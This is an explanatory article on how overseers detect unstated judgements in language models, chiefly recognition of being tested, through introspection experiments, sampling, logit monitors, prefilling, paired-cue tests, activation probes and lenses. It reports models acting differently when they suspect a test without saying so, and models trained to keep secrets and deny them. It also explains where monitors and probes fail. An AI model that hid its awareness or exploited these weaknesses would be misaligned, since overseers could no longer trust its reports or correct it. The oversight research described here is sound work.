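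A follow-up question after the comments stays closer to the original event, because the model can still draw on its activations from the earlier text. But the question is also new input and can prompt an inference the model had not made before. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) raises this objection to questions about evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that someone is testing it.

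In figures from the UK AI Security Institute, Claude Opus 4.5 identified 12.5% of test contexts when asked after an interaction, and Opus 4.6 identified 45.5%. Spontaneous mentions of being tested fell from 11.0% to 2.3% between the two versions. Opus 4.6 may have recognised more tests without mentioning them, or it may only have been better at working out the answer once asked. Either way, a fall in spontaneous mentions is poor evidence of a fall in recognition. Such mentions are rare in many models. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026), 11 of 15 models voiced evaluation awareness in under 5% of their reasoning traces in every condition.

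The overseer can ask a second model, which has seen only the transcript, the same follow-up question. If it gives the same answer, the first model may have inferred that answer from the text. The second has to be a different model, because a copy of the first would recompute the same activations from the same text.

### How well models report their own states

To check a model's report of its internal state, researchers need to know that state independently, and the surest way is to set it themselves. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) recorded Claude models' activations for requests such as "Tell me about dust", subtracted the average activations for other words, and used the difference as a direction for the concept. Lindsey then added this direction to the activations during another conversation. In the prompt, Lindsey told the model that a researcher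 could inject "thoughts" and asked whether it detected one and what it was about.

At the best layer and strength, Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept in about 20% of trials, reporting the injection before it wrote the word. In 100 trials without an injection, the production models never reported one. Injection also didn't make Opus 4.1 more likely to answer yes to unrelated questions. When the prompt omitted the explanation and asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, injection raised the share of yes answers from 20% to 42%, but only 2 of 50 replies suggested that the model had detected the concept.

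Other researchers have run the test on open models. The table includes results from *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026), *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), and *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026). The last used a version of the test for models that also take images.

| Source | Model | Reports an injection | Also names the concept | False alarms |
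|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey | Claude Opus 4.1 | – | about 20% | 0 of 100 |
| Lederman and Mahowald | Qwen3-235B | up to 53.9% | up to 13.9% | 0 of 30 |
| Lederman and Mahowald | Llama 3.1 405B | up to 31.7% | up to 12.9% | 0 of 50 |
| *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* | Gemma 3 27B | 10.8% | 4.6% | 0% |
| *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* | Gemma 3 27B, refusal direction removed | 63.8% | 24.1% | 7.3% |
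| *Did I See It or Think It?* | Gemma 3 27B | 44.7% | 34.7% | 0.3% of 972 |

The figures marked "up to" are for the best layer, which can differ between the two columns. Some false-alarm counts come from few trials, and zero false alarms in 30 trials is compatible with a true rate of almost 10%.

Even a correct detection may carry little information. Qwen guessed "apple" in 74.8% of its wrong answers about the concept, so it often detected an injection without identifying the concept. At one of its most sensitive settings, it also generated claims that it felt as though it had hands in 29% of trials. Lederman and Mahowald still conclude that the effect is real, because such claims were rarer than reports of injection at the same settings. *Feeling the Strength but Not the Source* (2025) is more sceptical, and argues that a general shift towards "yes" can explain answers to yes-or-no detection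 questions.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, added trials in which they told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept, but left its activations alone. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B often reported an injected thought in these trials too. When "manipulated prompt" was offered as a separate answer, the models still couldn't distinguish it from an injected thought. Their reports may therefore reflect a general sense that something is odd. That would be of little use to an overseer, because most silent computation is routine, such as working out "Japan" on the way to "Yen".

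Denials are also unreliable because training can teach a model to deny having internal states. The two rows for Gemma 3 in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* show how much detection this can hide. Removing the direction associated with refusals raised detection by 53 points but caused some false alarms. Kulveit (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, found that a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model denied in its answers that anything had been injected, even though its middle layers carried clear signs of detecting the injections. Giving the model an accurate explanation of how introspection could work in such models raised its sensitivity from 0.3% to 39.9%, with only 0.6% more false positives.

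*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026) tested eight smaller open models and found no ability to report changes to their computation. Their AUROC was 0.5007, where guessing gives 0.5. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen altered run scores higher than a randomly chosen unaltered one, with ties counting half. Yet in the two models where Ferrara had calibrated the strength of the changes, linear probes detected them with 95.8% and 75.0% accuracy. One model, Qwen2.5-7B, always gave the same yes-or-no answer but tended to state lower confidence after a change (AUROC 0.647). An overseer who asks a model about itself should therefore also ask how confident it is.

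In *LLM Introspection*, a December 2026 review of a year of these experiments, Shiller (2026) calls the results "fairly messy" and concludes that other explanations generally undermine the case for introspection. For an overseer, the low hit rates matter more than whether the ability counts as introspection. Suppose a model reports real hidden judgements as well as Opus 4.1 names injected concepts, with 20% hits and no false alarms. If the overseer initially thinks there is a 50% chance that a hidden judgement is present, the model's denial lowers that only to 44%.

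### Sampling the same prompt many times

Software running a language model usually picks each token at random, according to the model's probabilities, so the same prompt can produce different responses. If a model states a suspicion in 2% of its responses to a prompt, one response will almost certainly miss it, but 100 responses have an 87% chance of including it. A single clear statement is good evidence that the model can form the suspicion in response to that prompt, although it may have done so only in that run. If none of the 100 responses contains the suspicion, the overseer can be 95% confident that the model states it less than 3% of the time, but the model may still form it every time and never state it.

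The overseer can calculate how likely a rare remark is instead of waiting for the model to write it. A logit monitor does this using the model's logits, the raw scores that determine its next-token probabilities. It inserts a fixed sentence, such as "The user might be testing", at each sentence boundary in the chain of thought. One forward pass gives the probability of each token in the inserted sentence, and the product of these is the probability that the model would have written the whole sentence there. If each word were one token and the probabilities were 0.2, 0.1, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.4, the product would be 0.0012. The monitor needs no training and doesn't read activations, but it needs an interface that returns probabilities for text the overseer supplies.

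One test on Kimi K2.5 compared prompts from Fortress, a set of security and public-safety evaluations, with prompts from WildChat, a collection of real users' conversations. Each prompt's score was the highest value the monitor reached. With one response per prompt, the monitor separated the two sets with an AUROC of 0.79. Counting the responses in which the model voiced suspicion reached only 0.75 with 100 responses per prompt. At the start of the chain of thought, before the model had written anything, the monitor scored 0.74, and the sentence "This is clearly a test" raised this to 0.83. The monitor also beat counting on Qwen3-32B and on a second set of test prompts.

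Leaving out the responses that voiced suspicion lowered the AUROC by less than 0.02. Whether a given response voiced suspicion explained 0.4% of the variation in the monitor's scores, while whether the prompt produced any such response in 100 attempts explained 24.9%. So Kimi K2.5's tendency to suspect a test seems to depend mostly on the prompt, and whether it mentions the suspicion in a given response is largely chance.

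A high score shows that the model is close to voicing a suspicion, which is not quite the same as having one. A low score is harder to interpret, because training that made the sentence less likely could lower the score without changing what the model recognises. The test also labelled prompts by their source but, as Donnelly and colleagues point out, real users sometimes test models too, and a model may mistake a benchmark question for an ordinary request.

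### Starting the answer for the model

A model that would refuse to reveal something may reveal it if the overseer writes the first words of its answer, a technique called prefilling. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, tested this on models that they had trained to use a secret while denying that they knew it:

- The Taboo models gave hints about a secret word ("gold", "moon" or "flag") but never wrote it.
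- The side-constraint model received an extra instruction in Base64, an encoding that turns text into strings of letters and digits. It followed the instruction without revealing it.
- The user-gender models answered questions as if they knew that the user was female, or male, but denied knowing.

A weaker model acted as the auditor. It was told what kind of secret to look for and had to guess the secret from a response and any information a given method added. It had one guess at the word or the gender and five at the encoded instruction, of which only the closest counted.

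When prompts asked for the secret directly, two black-box methods worked best. The first, prefilling, starts the model's answer with words such as "My secret is:". The second has the model write the user's next message, in which the user guesses the secret. Both succeeded more than 90% of the time for the encoded instruction and the user's gender. The second may work because the model was trained to keep the secret only when writing as the assistant. Showing the model many examples of assistants that reveal secrets didn't work well, and neither did making its sampling more random. Methods that read activations beat guessing from the response alone in these two settings but did worse than prefilling, partly because a model can refuse a direct question without representing the secret in its activations. Black-box tools also did best in AuditBench, a later benchmark of models with hidden behaviours.

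Nearly every method failed on the Taboo models, whose training had strongly suppressed the English secret word. Prefilling worked notably better when the researchers asked for the word in another language, so one failed prefill is weak evidence that a model has no secret. Each of these secrets was also created by one short round of fine-tuning, and secrets that arise over long training may be harder to draw out.

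A successful prefill needs a control as well. A model that has to complete "My secret is:" will write something whether or not it has a secret, much as Qwen kept guessing "apple". The overseer should run the same prefill on a version of the model without the suspected secret and look for answers that only the suspect model gives.

### Varying the prompt and comparing behaviour

An overseer who doesn't know what to ask about can have another model write the prompts. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin et al., 2026) automated this for hiring, loan and university admission decisions. For each task, a language model reads 30 sample applications, but not the target model's responses, and suggests features that might sway a decision. For each feature, it then rewrites many applications in two versions, one with the feature and one without. The procedure flags a feature if it changes the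 target model's decisions by more than chance would and the model cites it in at most 30% of its responses to the pairs where the decision flipped.

Claude Sonnet 4 approved loans 3.7 percentage points more often when one added sentence identified the applicant as a member of a minority religion. It mentioned religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision flipped. In one pair of applications, it treated the same debt-to-income ratio as prohibitive in one and acceptable in the other. The method also found effects that earlier manual studies had not covered, such as a preference for applicants who speak Spanish. A model suggests which features to test, so the method can't find the effect of a feature that this model doesn't suggest.

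The same arithmetic works for a single cue chosen by hand. Suppose the overseer writes 1,000 risky requests in two versions that differ only in a folder name, "eval_run" or "client_run". The model refuses 400 requests in the first version and 350 in the second, a difference of 5 percentage points. The uncertainty depends on the pairs where the model's behaviour changed. Say b = 90 requests met a refusal only with "eval_run" and c = 40 only with "client_run". With n pairs, the difference and its standard error are

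d = (b − c)/n = 50/1,000 = 0.05

SE = √(b + c − (b − c)²/n)/n = √127.5/1,000 ≈ 0.011.

The 95% confidence interval is d ± 1.96 × SE, or about 2.8 to 7.2 points. McNemar's test, which Arcuschin and colleagues also use, compares b with c. Its statistic, (b − c)²/(b + c), is 19.2 here, far above the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5% level.

To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference d at that level, the overseer needs about

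n = (1.96·√p + 0.84·√(p − d²))²/d²

pairs, where p is the share of pairs whose outcome changes. For a five-point gap with p = 0.13, as in the example, this gives 406 pairs. The result for religion implies a similar share, roughly 14%. If 30% of outcomes change, the requirement rises to about 940 pairs. Without pairing, the overseer would need about 1,470 separate requests for each version. Searching through many cues also costs more, because some will appear to matter by luck. Testing 50 cues with a correspondingly stricter threshold takes about 885 pairs for each.

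A clear difference between outputs with and without the cue shows that the cue affects the output. If the model never mentions the cue, some unexpressed computation must link the two, but the difference doesn't show what that computation is. The word "eval" might lead the model to classify the prompt as a test, or it might just be more common in texts where refusals follow. Testing several cues with the same meaning but different wording would help distinguish these explanations. The overseer can compare anything countable, including refusals, errors, or the type hints that one specially trained model adds to its code when it classifies a prompt as a test.

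If the interval is narrow and centred on zero, the cue has little average effect on that behaviour for those prompts. The cue could still push some requests towards refusal and others away from it, so that b and c are equal. To check, the overseer can run identical prompts twice and see how often the outcome changes through random sampling alone. If outcomes change more often than that when the cue is added, the cue is affecting individual requests in opposite directions, and the effects cancel in the average.

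### Training the model to answer honestly

The most demanding procedure is to fine-tune the model on questions about itself whose true answers are known, then ask it what the overseer wants to know. Ferrara used this to check that a faulty test had not caused the eight open models' poor results. A model fine-tuned to report changes to its activations correctly classified 100 altered and 100 unaltered runs, even though its training had not included the directions used in the test. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, training a single added vector raised Gemma 3's detection of new concepts by 75 points without increasing false positives. Such a small change suggests that the model already had most of the mechanisms it needed to detect them.

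An honest-looking answer after fine-tuning still needs outside confirmation because, as Singh and colleagues warn, fine-tuning may give a model a new mechanism for the task instead of revealing an ability it already had. If the retrained model still denies a secret, the honesty it learned on the training questions may not have carried over to questions about that secret. The questions with known answers therefore need to resemble those about the suspected secret as closely as possible, and the overseer should keep some of them out of training to measure how well the honesty transfers.

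### Results that no output can reveal

No test on outputs can detect surplus computation, because its result doesn't affect the output on any prompt, and questions, prefilled answers and altered cues are all prompts. If the model is translating the Portuguese letter and the overseer asks it for the weekday, a correct answer doesn't show that the model had worked out the weekday while translating. The logit monitor can't detect surplus computation either, because it reads only next-token probabilities.

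Fine-tuning is a partial exception, because the retrained model might report a result that the original never used. But the overseer would have to look inside the original model to learn whether it had computed that result.

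## Testing for a named suspicion with probes

An overseer who can read a model's activations can look for a judgement that hasn't affected the output. If the suspicion is specific enough to name, such as "the model takes this prompt for a test", a linear probe can check for it with almost no computation beyond running the model. It is hard to make sure that the probe measures the suspected property and not something that usually accompanies it.

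### Building a linear probe

The overseer starts with examples that differ in the suspected property and in as little else as possible. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) uses 16 pairs of prompts. One prompt in each pair tells the model it is talking to a real user, and the other tells it that it is talking to an AI evaluator.

Next, the overseer runs the model on every example and records the activation at one layer and one token position. The last token of the prompt is a common choice, because the activation there can depend on all the earlier tokens. Nobody knows the best layer in advance, so researchers usually build a probe at each layer and compare them.

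The simplest way to turn these activations into a probe is to take the difference of their means:

v = (1/n) Σᵢ (aᵢ⁺ − aᵢ⁻)

score(x) = a(x) · v / ‖v‖

Here aᵢ⁺ and aᵢ⁻ are the activations for the test version and the ordinary version of pair i, n is the number of pairs, a(x) is the activation for a new prompt x, and ‖v‖ is the length of v. Suppose each activation had only two numbers, and the average was (5, 2) for tests and (2, −2) for ordinary prompts. Then v is (3, 4), with length 5, and a new activation of (4, 1) scores (4 × 3 + 1 × 4)/5 = 3.2. The two averages score 4.6 and −0.4, so the new prompt's score is closer to the test average.

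The main alternative, logistic regression, gives a probability:

p(x) = 1/(1 + e^−(w·a(x) + b))

A computer searches for the weights w and the constant b that minimise

−Σᵢ [yᵢ ln pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) ln(1 − pᵢ)] + λ‖w‖²,

where yᵢ is 1 for a test and 0 for an ordinary prompt. The first part penalises confident mistakes and the second penalises large weights. With 4,096 weights, a probe can almost always separate 2,000 examples perfectly, even if someone labelled them by tossing a coin. Only examples left out of the fitting can reveal whether it learned anything general.

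Researchers also use these held-out examples to set the threshold above which a score counts as a detection. Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, chose the threshold that maximised the share of tests detected plus the share of ordinary prompts correctly left unflagged. This gives the two error rates equal weight, which is reasonable in the laboratory but a poor choice when real cases are rare.

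Finally, the overseer tests the probe on a different kind of text. For example, a probe built from announcements about users and evaluators should also separate benchmark questions from real users' requests when neither contains such an announcement.

### What else a probe may have learned

A probe can score well by memorising its examples. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this on probes that read words' grammatical roles from ELMo, an early language model. They assigned each word in the vocabulary one of 45 roles at random and trained a second probe to predict those. Because the roles are random, the second probe can succeed only by memorising which word has which role. Their measure, selectivity, is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on this control task.

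A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real roles and 71.2% on the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. The network's accuracy on the real task is therefore much weaker evidence of what ELMo represents than the linear probe's.

A control can also target a particular shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) studied probes that separate successful from failed activations along a chain of thought. Such a probe might learn only that late positions succeed more often. The paper therefore shuffles the labels among activations at the same position, which preserves each position's success rate but removes any other link between activations and labels. The real probes beat these controls by an average of 0.26 to 0.28 in AUROC, where guessing gives 0.5, so they detected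 more than position.

A probe meant to detect evaluation awareness may instead detect format, since benchmark questions tend to have rigid layouts and lettered options, while users write freely. In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) used four sets of prompts to separate format from purpose and trained two probes on Llama 3.1 8B. The training data for the standard probe included only benchmark questions and users' requests, while the paired probe was trained on all four sets.

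| Prompts | Standard probe: classed as tests (%) | Paired probe: classed as tests (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | 98.8 | 98.5 |
| Opening lines from a dialogue benchmark | 0.0 | 100.0 |
| Users' requests | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Users' requests rewritten as benchmark questions | 94.5 | 7.2 |

The standard probe had learned to detect a benchmark's layout. Rewriting users' requests in an academic tone while keeping their layout had almost no effect.

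Devbunova concludes that the paired probe learned the underlying concept. That conclusion seems too strong, because the probe's test prompts came from the same four sources as its training prompts, and it may have learned to recognise the sources. The probe classed every opening line from a casual dialogue as a test, though such lines give a model little reason to suspect one.

### Early evidence of evaluation awareness

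Nguyen and colleagues provided the early result on Llama-3.3-70B. They built a probe from each of six sets of contrasting examples at each of 80 layers, then kept the probe from the best layer for each set. On 400 prompts labelled as testing or deployment (ordinary use), these six probes had AUROCs from 0.642 to 0.829, and the one chosen for further work scored 0.816. Random directions scored 0.517, prompt length 0.584, and a count of special characters 0.598.

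Nguyen and colleagues then applied this probe to four sets of prompts designed to test models for deception. It classed 37% of the prompts in one set as test-like, and 81%, 94% and 100% in the others. They suggest that models already represent such tests as artificial, which would make the tests poor guides to behaviour in ordinary use.

The comparisons with length and special characters were too weak to support this. In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) trained a classifier on only the words in the same 400 prompts, and it reached 0.993. The testing prompts are synthetic multiple-choice questions and the deployment prompts are real requests, so words such as "choices" and "write" distinguish them. The probe could have scored well by relying on vocabulary, though this doesn't prove that it did. On a different model, Devbunova's probes classed none of the prompts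 from two benchmarks of harmful requests as tests. What a probe flags seems to depend heavily on the examples used to train it.

Noël measured that dependence by adding six announcements of a test and six of ordinary use to identical task text, then building a probe from each of the 36 pairs for every model. Across four sizes of Qwen2.5, 21 of the pairs made larger models look more aware and 15 made them look less aware. Two probes built from the same wording but different tasks pointed in almost the same direction (cosine similarity 0.9995, where 1 means identical), while two built from different wordings had a similarity of only 0.37. Noël estimates that a fair comparison between models needs about nine wordings; most studies use one. Adding test questions doesn't help much, because the variation comes from how each model responds to each wording.

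### Models with a visible sign of awareness

These studies label prompts by their source, so they have no independent record of whether the model recognised a test. One remedy is to train a model to give a visible sign whenever it recognises one.

In *Can Models be Evaluation Aware Without Explicit Verbalization?*, Kroiz, Kocher and Hua describe such a model, based on Llama Nemotron 49B. Further training taught it to write Python type hints (optional notes on what kind of data a piece of code handles) during tests but not in ordinary use. Even with written reasoning switched off, it used more type hints when the prompt suggested it was being tested.

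The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) measured how much of this awareness a simple version of the model does not state in its output. With reasoning on, the model used type hints in about 70% of tests and 12% of ordinary cases, and it mentioned being tested in nearly all the responses that made up the difference. When the prompt told it to answer without reasoning, it used type hints in about 25% of tests and 11% of ordinary cases, and it almost never mentioned being tested.

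The researchers then regenerated responses that mentioned a test, up to 20 times each, until the mention disappeared. About half of the replacements still contained type hints. A chain of thought can reflect a suspicion of being tested without stating it, for example through a focus on "professional coding standards", so these type hints don't all show unexpressed awareness. UK AISI roughly attributes 15 percentage points of the remaining type-hint use to such indirect reasoning, 15 to awareness that doesn't pass through the text, and 10 to the ordinary rate of type-hint use.

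Montoya, Haskins and Adams, in *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, combined this approach with probes. After they removed every detected mention of testing from the reasoning, their Nemotron model still used type hints 7.0 percentage points more often in tests than in ordinary use. In a smaller Qwen3.5 model, the gap was 65.3 points. They trained linear probes only on text unrelated to coding, then applied them to the coding responses with the mentions removed. The probes separated tests from ordinary use with an AUROC of 0.81 in Nemotron and 0.71 in Qwen3.5.

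This is better evidence than a high score on benchmark questions, because the probes had to generalize to a different kind of text and the type hints confirm that the model distinguished the two contexts. But the probe worked better on the model with the smaller behavioural gap, so its accuracy does not indicate how strongly awareness affects behaviour.

Donnelly and colleagues set a harder test. They trained Qwen3.5-27B to put a section sign (§) in its answer whenever it judged that it was being tested, and not to mention the subject in its reasoning. The sign labels each prompt. Telling the model that the prompt wasn't an evaluation cut its use of the sign to under 1%.

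None of ten linear probes predicted the sign reliably. The best had a median AUROC of 0.661 across four sets of prompts. It scored 0.850 and 0.794 on two sets and close to chance on the other two. A probe built from 16 contrasting pairs scored 0.931 on one benchmark and below 0.5 on the other three sets. Every prompt in that benchmark starts with "Answer" or "Make", and this first word alone predicts the sign with an AUROC of 0.973.

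These poor results may be partly due to the label. The model's use of the sign correlated with how much a prompt looked like a test question, which its original version often remarked on, but not with suspicions about the purpose of a request. Donnelly and colleagues also built the probes on the original model, and the later training may have changed the relevant directions. Unlike the type-hint models, which respond to triggers learned in training, this model has to infer from cues in the prompt that it is being tested.

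### Awareness in models without special training

In ordinary models, probe scores correlate only weakly with what the model says. Heidari and colleagues found a layer in each of six open models where a probe reached an AUROC above 0.7. But the correlation between the probe's score for each prompt and how clearly the model voiced awareness never exceeded 0.19, which is about what random directions gave in most of the models. At least 93.9% of each model's responses expressed no awareness, so there was little variation for the probe's score to correlate with. The weak correlation could mean that the models have awareness they don't express, or that the probe measures something else.

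*Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* surveyed open models on agentic scenarios, in which a model acts on its own and has an opportunity to misbehave. Most of the models almost never mentioned being tested. Awareness depended more on whether the task was plausible than on whether the scenario was realistic, and it vanished even in capable models when the researchers removed instructions for the models to reflect on their own thinking. The paper also distinguishes context probes, which detect whether a model recognises its situation, from behaviour probes, which detect what it chooses to do. An overseer needs that distinction because a model can recognise a test without behaving differently.

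Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, examined where in the network probes best detect evaluation awareness. For each of 11 models, the table gives the probe's AUROC at the best layer, that layer's depth (0 is the bottom of the network, 1 the top), and how accurately the model answered when asked directly whether a prompt came from a test.

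| Model | Best AUROC | Depth of best layer | Accuracy when asked (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 0.711 | 0.33 | 56.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 0.791 | 0.96 | 49.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.792 | 0.97 | 47.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.690 | 0.56 | 59.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.754 | 0.02 | 61.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.730 | 0.03 | 58.8 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.756 | 0.89 | 77.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.660 | 0.98 | 61.0 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.586 | 0.30 | 50.7 |
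| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.873 | 0.38 | 50.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.694 | 0.43 | 51.5 |

Manek reads this as a shift from late layers in small models to early layers in large ones, perhaps because large models represent the context sooner and more abstractly. The extreme values may instead reflect differences in the prompts' vocabulary. Qwen 2.5 14B has 48 layers, so a depth of 0.021 is the first layer, and Manek records activations before each layer's attention step. No information has moved between tokens at that point, so a probe can respond only to which tokens the prompt contains, and these prompts are easy to separate by vocabulary.

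Noël also found that the best layer depends heavily on the sample of prompts. AUROC varies so little near its peak that a different sample typically moves the best layer across 26% of the network, and by as much as 83%. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) reports that the best layer is at a median of 0.46 of the network's depth across 35 open models. For now, an overseer should search every layer of each new model rather than rely on a rule based on model size.

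### Reading an answer before the model writes it

Probes give clearer results when every transcript supplies a reliable label, as with a model's final answer. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, studied the open reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B on multiple-choice questions with four options. At successive points in the chain of thought, they tried to predict the answer the model would eventually give in three ways:

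- A probe read the activations up to that point.
- The researchers cut the reasoning off and made the model choose an answer.
- Another language model read the text so far and named the answer the reasoning had reached, if any.

Ordinary linear probes, which read one token at a time, did little better than guessing at any layer. Boppana and colleagues succeeded with an attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token so far and predicts from the weighted combination. A linear probe's failure at one position is therefore weak evidence that a model hasn't computed something.

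On MMLU-Redux, whose questions mostly test recall, the attention probe predicted the final answer with high accuracy from the start of the reasoning, long before the reader of the text could. For one question about the term "New World Order", the probe's confidence was above 90% from the first step, but DeepSeek-R1 still wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. In 215 of 522 responses, the probe's confidence stayed at 90% or more throughout.

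On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, all three methods started near chance and improved gradually. In DeepSeek-R1, the probe and the reader of the text improved at almost the same rate, which suggests that the written reasoning contributed to the answer. In GPT-OSS, the probe was still somewhat more accurate than the reader.

Boppana and colleagues call the reasoning on easy questions "performative", but an early answer isn't always final. On one question about Python, the probe reached 90% confidence in the answer for an older version of the language, then switched after the difference between versions came up in the written reasoning. Cutting the reasoning off also revealed most of the early answers, so an overseer without access to activations can often get the same information. A probe, however, can follow the answer at every token without extra runs of the model.

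### Alarms on live traffic

A probe that does well on a balanced test set can be wrong most of the time in use. Suppose it detects 95% of real cases and raises a false alarm on 1% of the others, and that one case in 1,000 is real. Out of 100,000 cases, 100 are real, and the probe flags 95 of them. It also flags 1% of the other 99,900, which is 999. Only 95 of its 1,094 alarms are right, or about 9%. In general, the share of alarms that are right is

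rπ / (rπ + f(1 − π)),

where r is the detection rate, f is the false-alarm rate and π is the share of cases that are real.

The false-alarm rate f would have to fall to about 0.1% for half of the alarms to be right, and to about 0.01% for 90% to be right. To be 95% confident that f is below 0.01%, the overseer would need to test about 30,000 harmless cases without a single false alarm.

Current probes for evaluation awareness are much weaker than the one in this example. If the scores of real and harmless cases follow bell curves of equal width, a probe needs an AUROC of about 0.997 to detect 95% of real cases with a 1% false-alarm rate. A probe with an AUROC of 0.81, the better of the two results Montoya and colleagues report, would detect only about 14% of real cases at the same false-alarm rate. If one case in 1,000 were real, about 1.4% of its alarms would be correct.

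A larger share of a probe's alarms are right if the judgement is common. Donnelly and colleagues' model put its sign on 14.8% of real users' prompts. At that frequency, 94% of the 95% probe's alarms would be right.

A probe that correctly detects "hacking" in a model's activations may be responding to a lecture on the subject. Computer security has had the same problem with harmless alerts for decades. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) cites a security centre that received 24,000 to 134,000 alerts a day, of which 0.01%, or roughly 2 to 13 a day, were true attacks. Another 49% correctly matched a suspicious pattern but had a legitimate business reason.

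The usual answer is to treat an alarm as a reason to look more closely. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) proposes running probes, which need little computation, on everything and sending uncertain cases to a language model, so that a false alarm at the first stage only uses extra computing time. If a second check had the same error rates as the first and its errors were independent, 90% of the cases flagged by both would be real. Two probes built from the same examples would share confounds, so their errors would not be independent. A language model that reads only the transcript makes different errors, but it can't confirm a judgement that doesn't appear there. For silent computation, the second check has to use other readings of the activations or new behavioural tests.

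A probe also has many chances to raise a false alarm in a long conversation. The main test set in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) has about 19 scored passages per session. If each harmless passage had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, 17% of harmless sessions would have at least one. A single false alarm can interrupt legitimate work, so the researchers set their thresholds on whole sessions. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) measures false alarms separately on harmless prompts that resemble attacks and on random long traffic, since a low rate on one doesn't guarantee a low rate on the other.

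An overseer could use an unreliable probe just to estimate how common a judgement is. If q is the share of cases flagged, the estimate is π = (q − f)/(r − f). But when real cases are rare, a small error in f can make the estimate badly wrong. In the example above, if f were 1.1% and the overseer believed it was 1%, the estimate would be about two cases in 1,000, twice the true figure.

### Properties nobody thought to test for

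Every probe is trained on labelled examples, so it can detect only a property that someone has already thought of. For example, an overseer might run an evaluation-awareness probe while a model comments on a short story written by a child. The overseer could get a low score and not know that the model has guessed the writer's age.

Adding more probes helps only up to a point. If 100 probes each had a false-alarm rate of 1% and made independent errors, at least one would fire on 63% of harmless cases. The overseer would still have checked for only 100 properties, all chosen in advance.

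## Reading activations as words with lenses

An overseer who hasn't thought of the young writer's age needs a method that supplies candidate concepts. A lens does this by scoring every token in the model's vocabulary against an activation and listing the tokens with the highest scores. The overseer still has to decide which of the listed words matter, but doesn't have to choose them in advance. If the model represents the writer as a child in a form a lens can read, a word like "child" should appear in the list.

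### The logit lens

The last step of a language model already turns activations into words. It rescales the final activation and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix W_U, which holds one row of weights for each token. This gives every token a score, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities. The logit lens applies the same step to an activation h from an earlier layer:

logit lens(h) = softmax(W_U · norm(h))

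The logit lens needs no training. It works because each layer adds to the residual stream instead of replacing it, so much of what a late layer holds reaches the output unchanged. An early layer may store a concept along a different direction from the one used at the output, in which case the logit lens lists unrelated fragments. Gurnee, Sofroniew, Pearce and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, tried it on Claude Sonnet 4.5 with a question whose answer, "red", depends on first identifying Mars. The logit lens listed "Mars" and "red" in the later layers, but fragments such as "vah" and "valea" below 58% of the model's depth.

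One remedy is the tuned lens, which adds a trained correction at each layer so that the readout matches the model's final output. It predicts that output better than other lenses do at every depth, which makes it worse at revealing unstated steps. On the Mars question, it ranked "red" first from 38% of the model's depth onwards, displacing the intermediate steps.

### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, published the Jacobian lens in July 2026. It corrects for changes between layers by measuring how a small change at one layer affects the last layer. Take an activation h_ℓ,t at layer ℓ and position t, and the final activation h_final,t′ at the same position or a later one. The Jacobian is a matrix of numbers. The entry in row i and column j is the change in the i-th number of the final activation for each unit of change in the j-th number of the earlier one. The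 lens averages these matrices over positions and over 1,000 passages of ordinary text, each 128 tokens long:

J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t], over all t, all t′ ≥ t and all passages

lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

The logit lens is the special case in which J_ℓ is the identity matrix, which leaves the activation as it is.

Suppose activations had only two numbers and the vocabulary only two words, with unembedding weights of (1, 0) for "spider" and (0, 1) for "eight". If the activation at a middle layer is (1, 4), the logit lens without the rescaling scores "spider" 1 and "eight" 4. But if the later layers, on average, swap the two numbers, J_ℓ h_ℓ is (4, 1), and the Jacobian lens ranks "spider" first.

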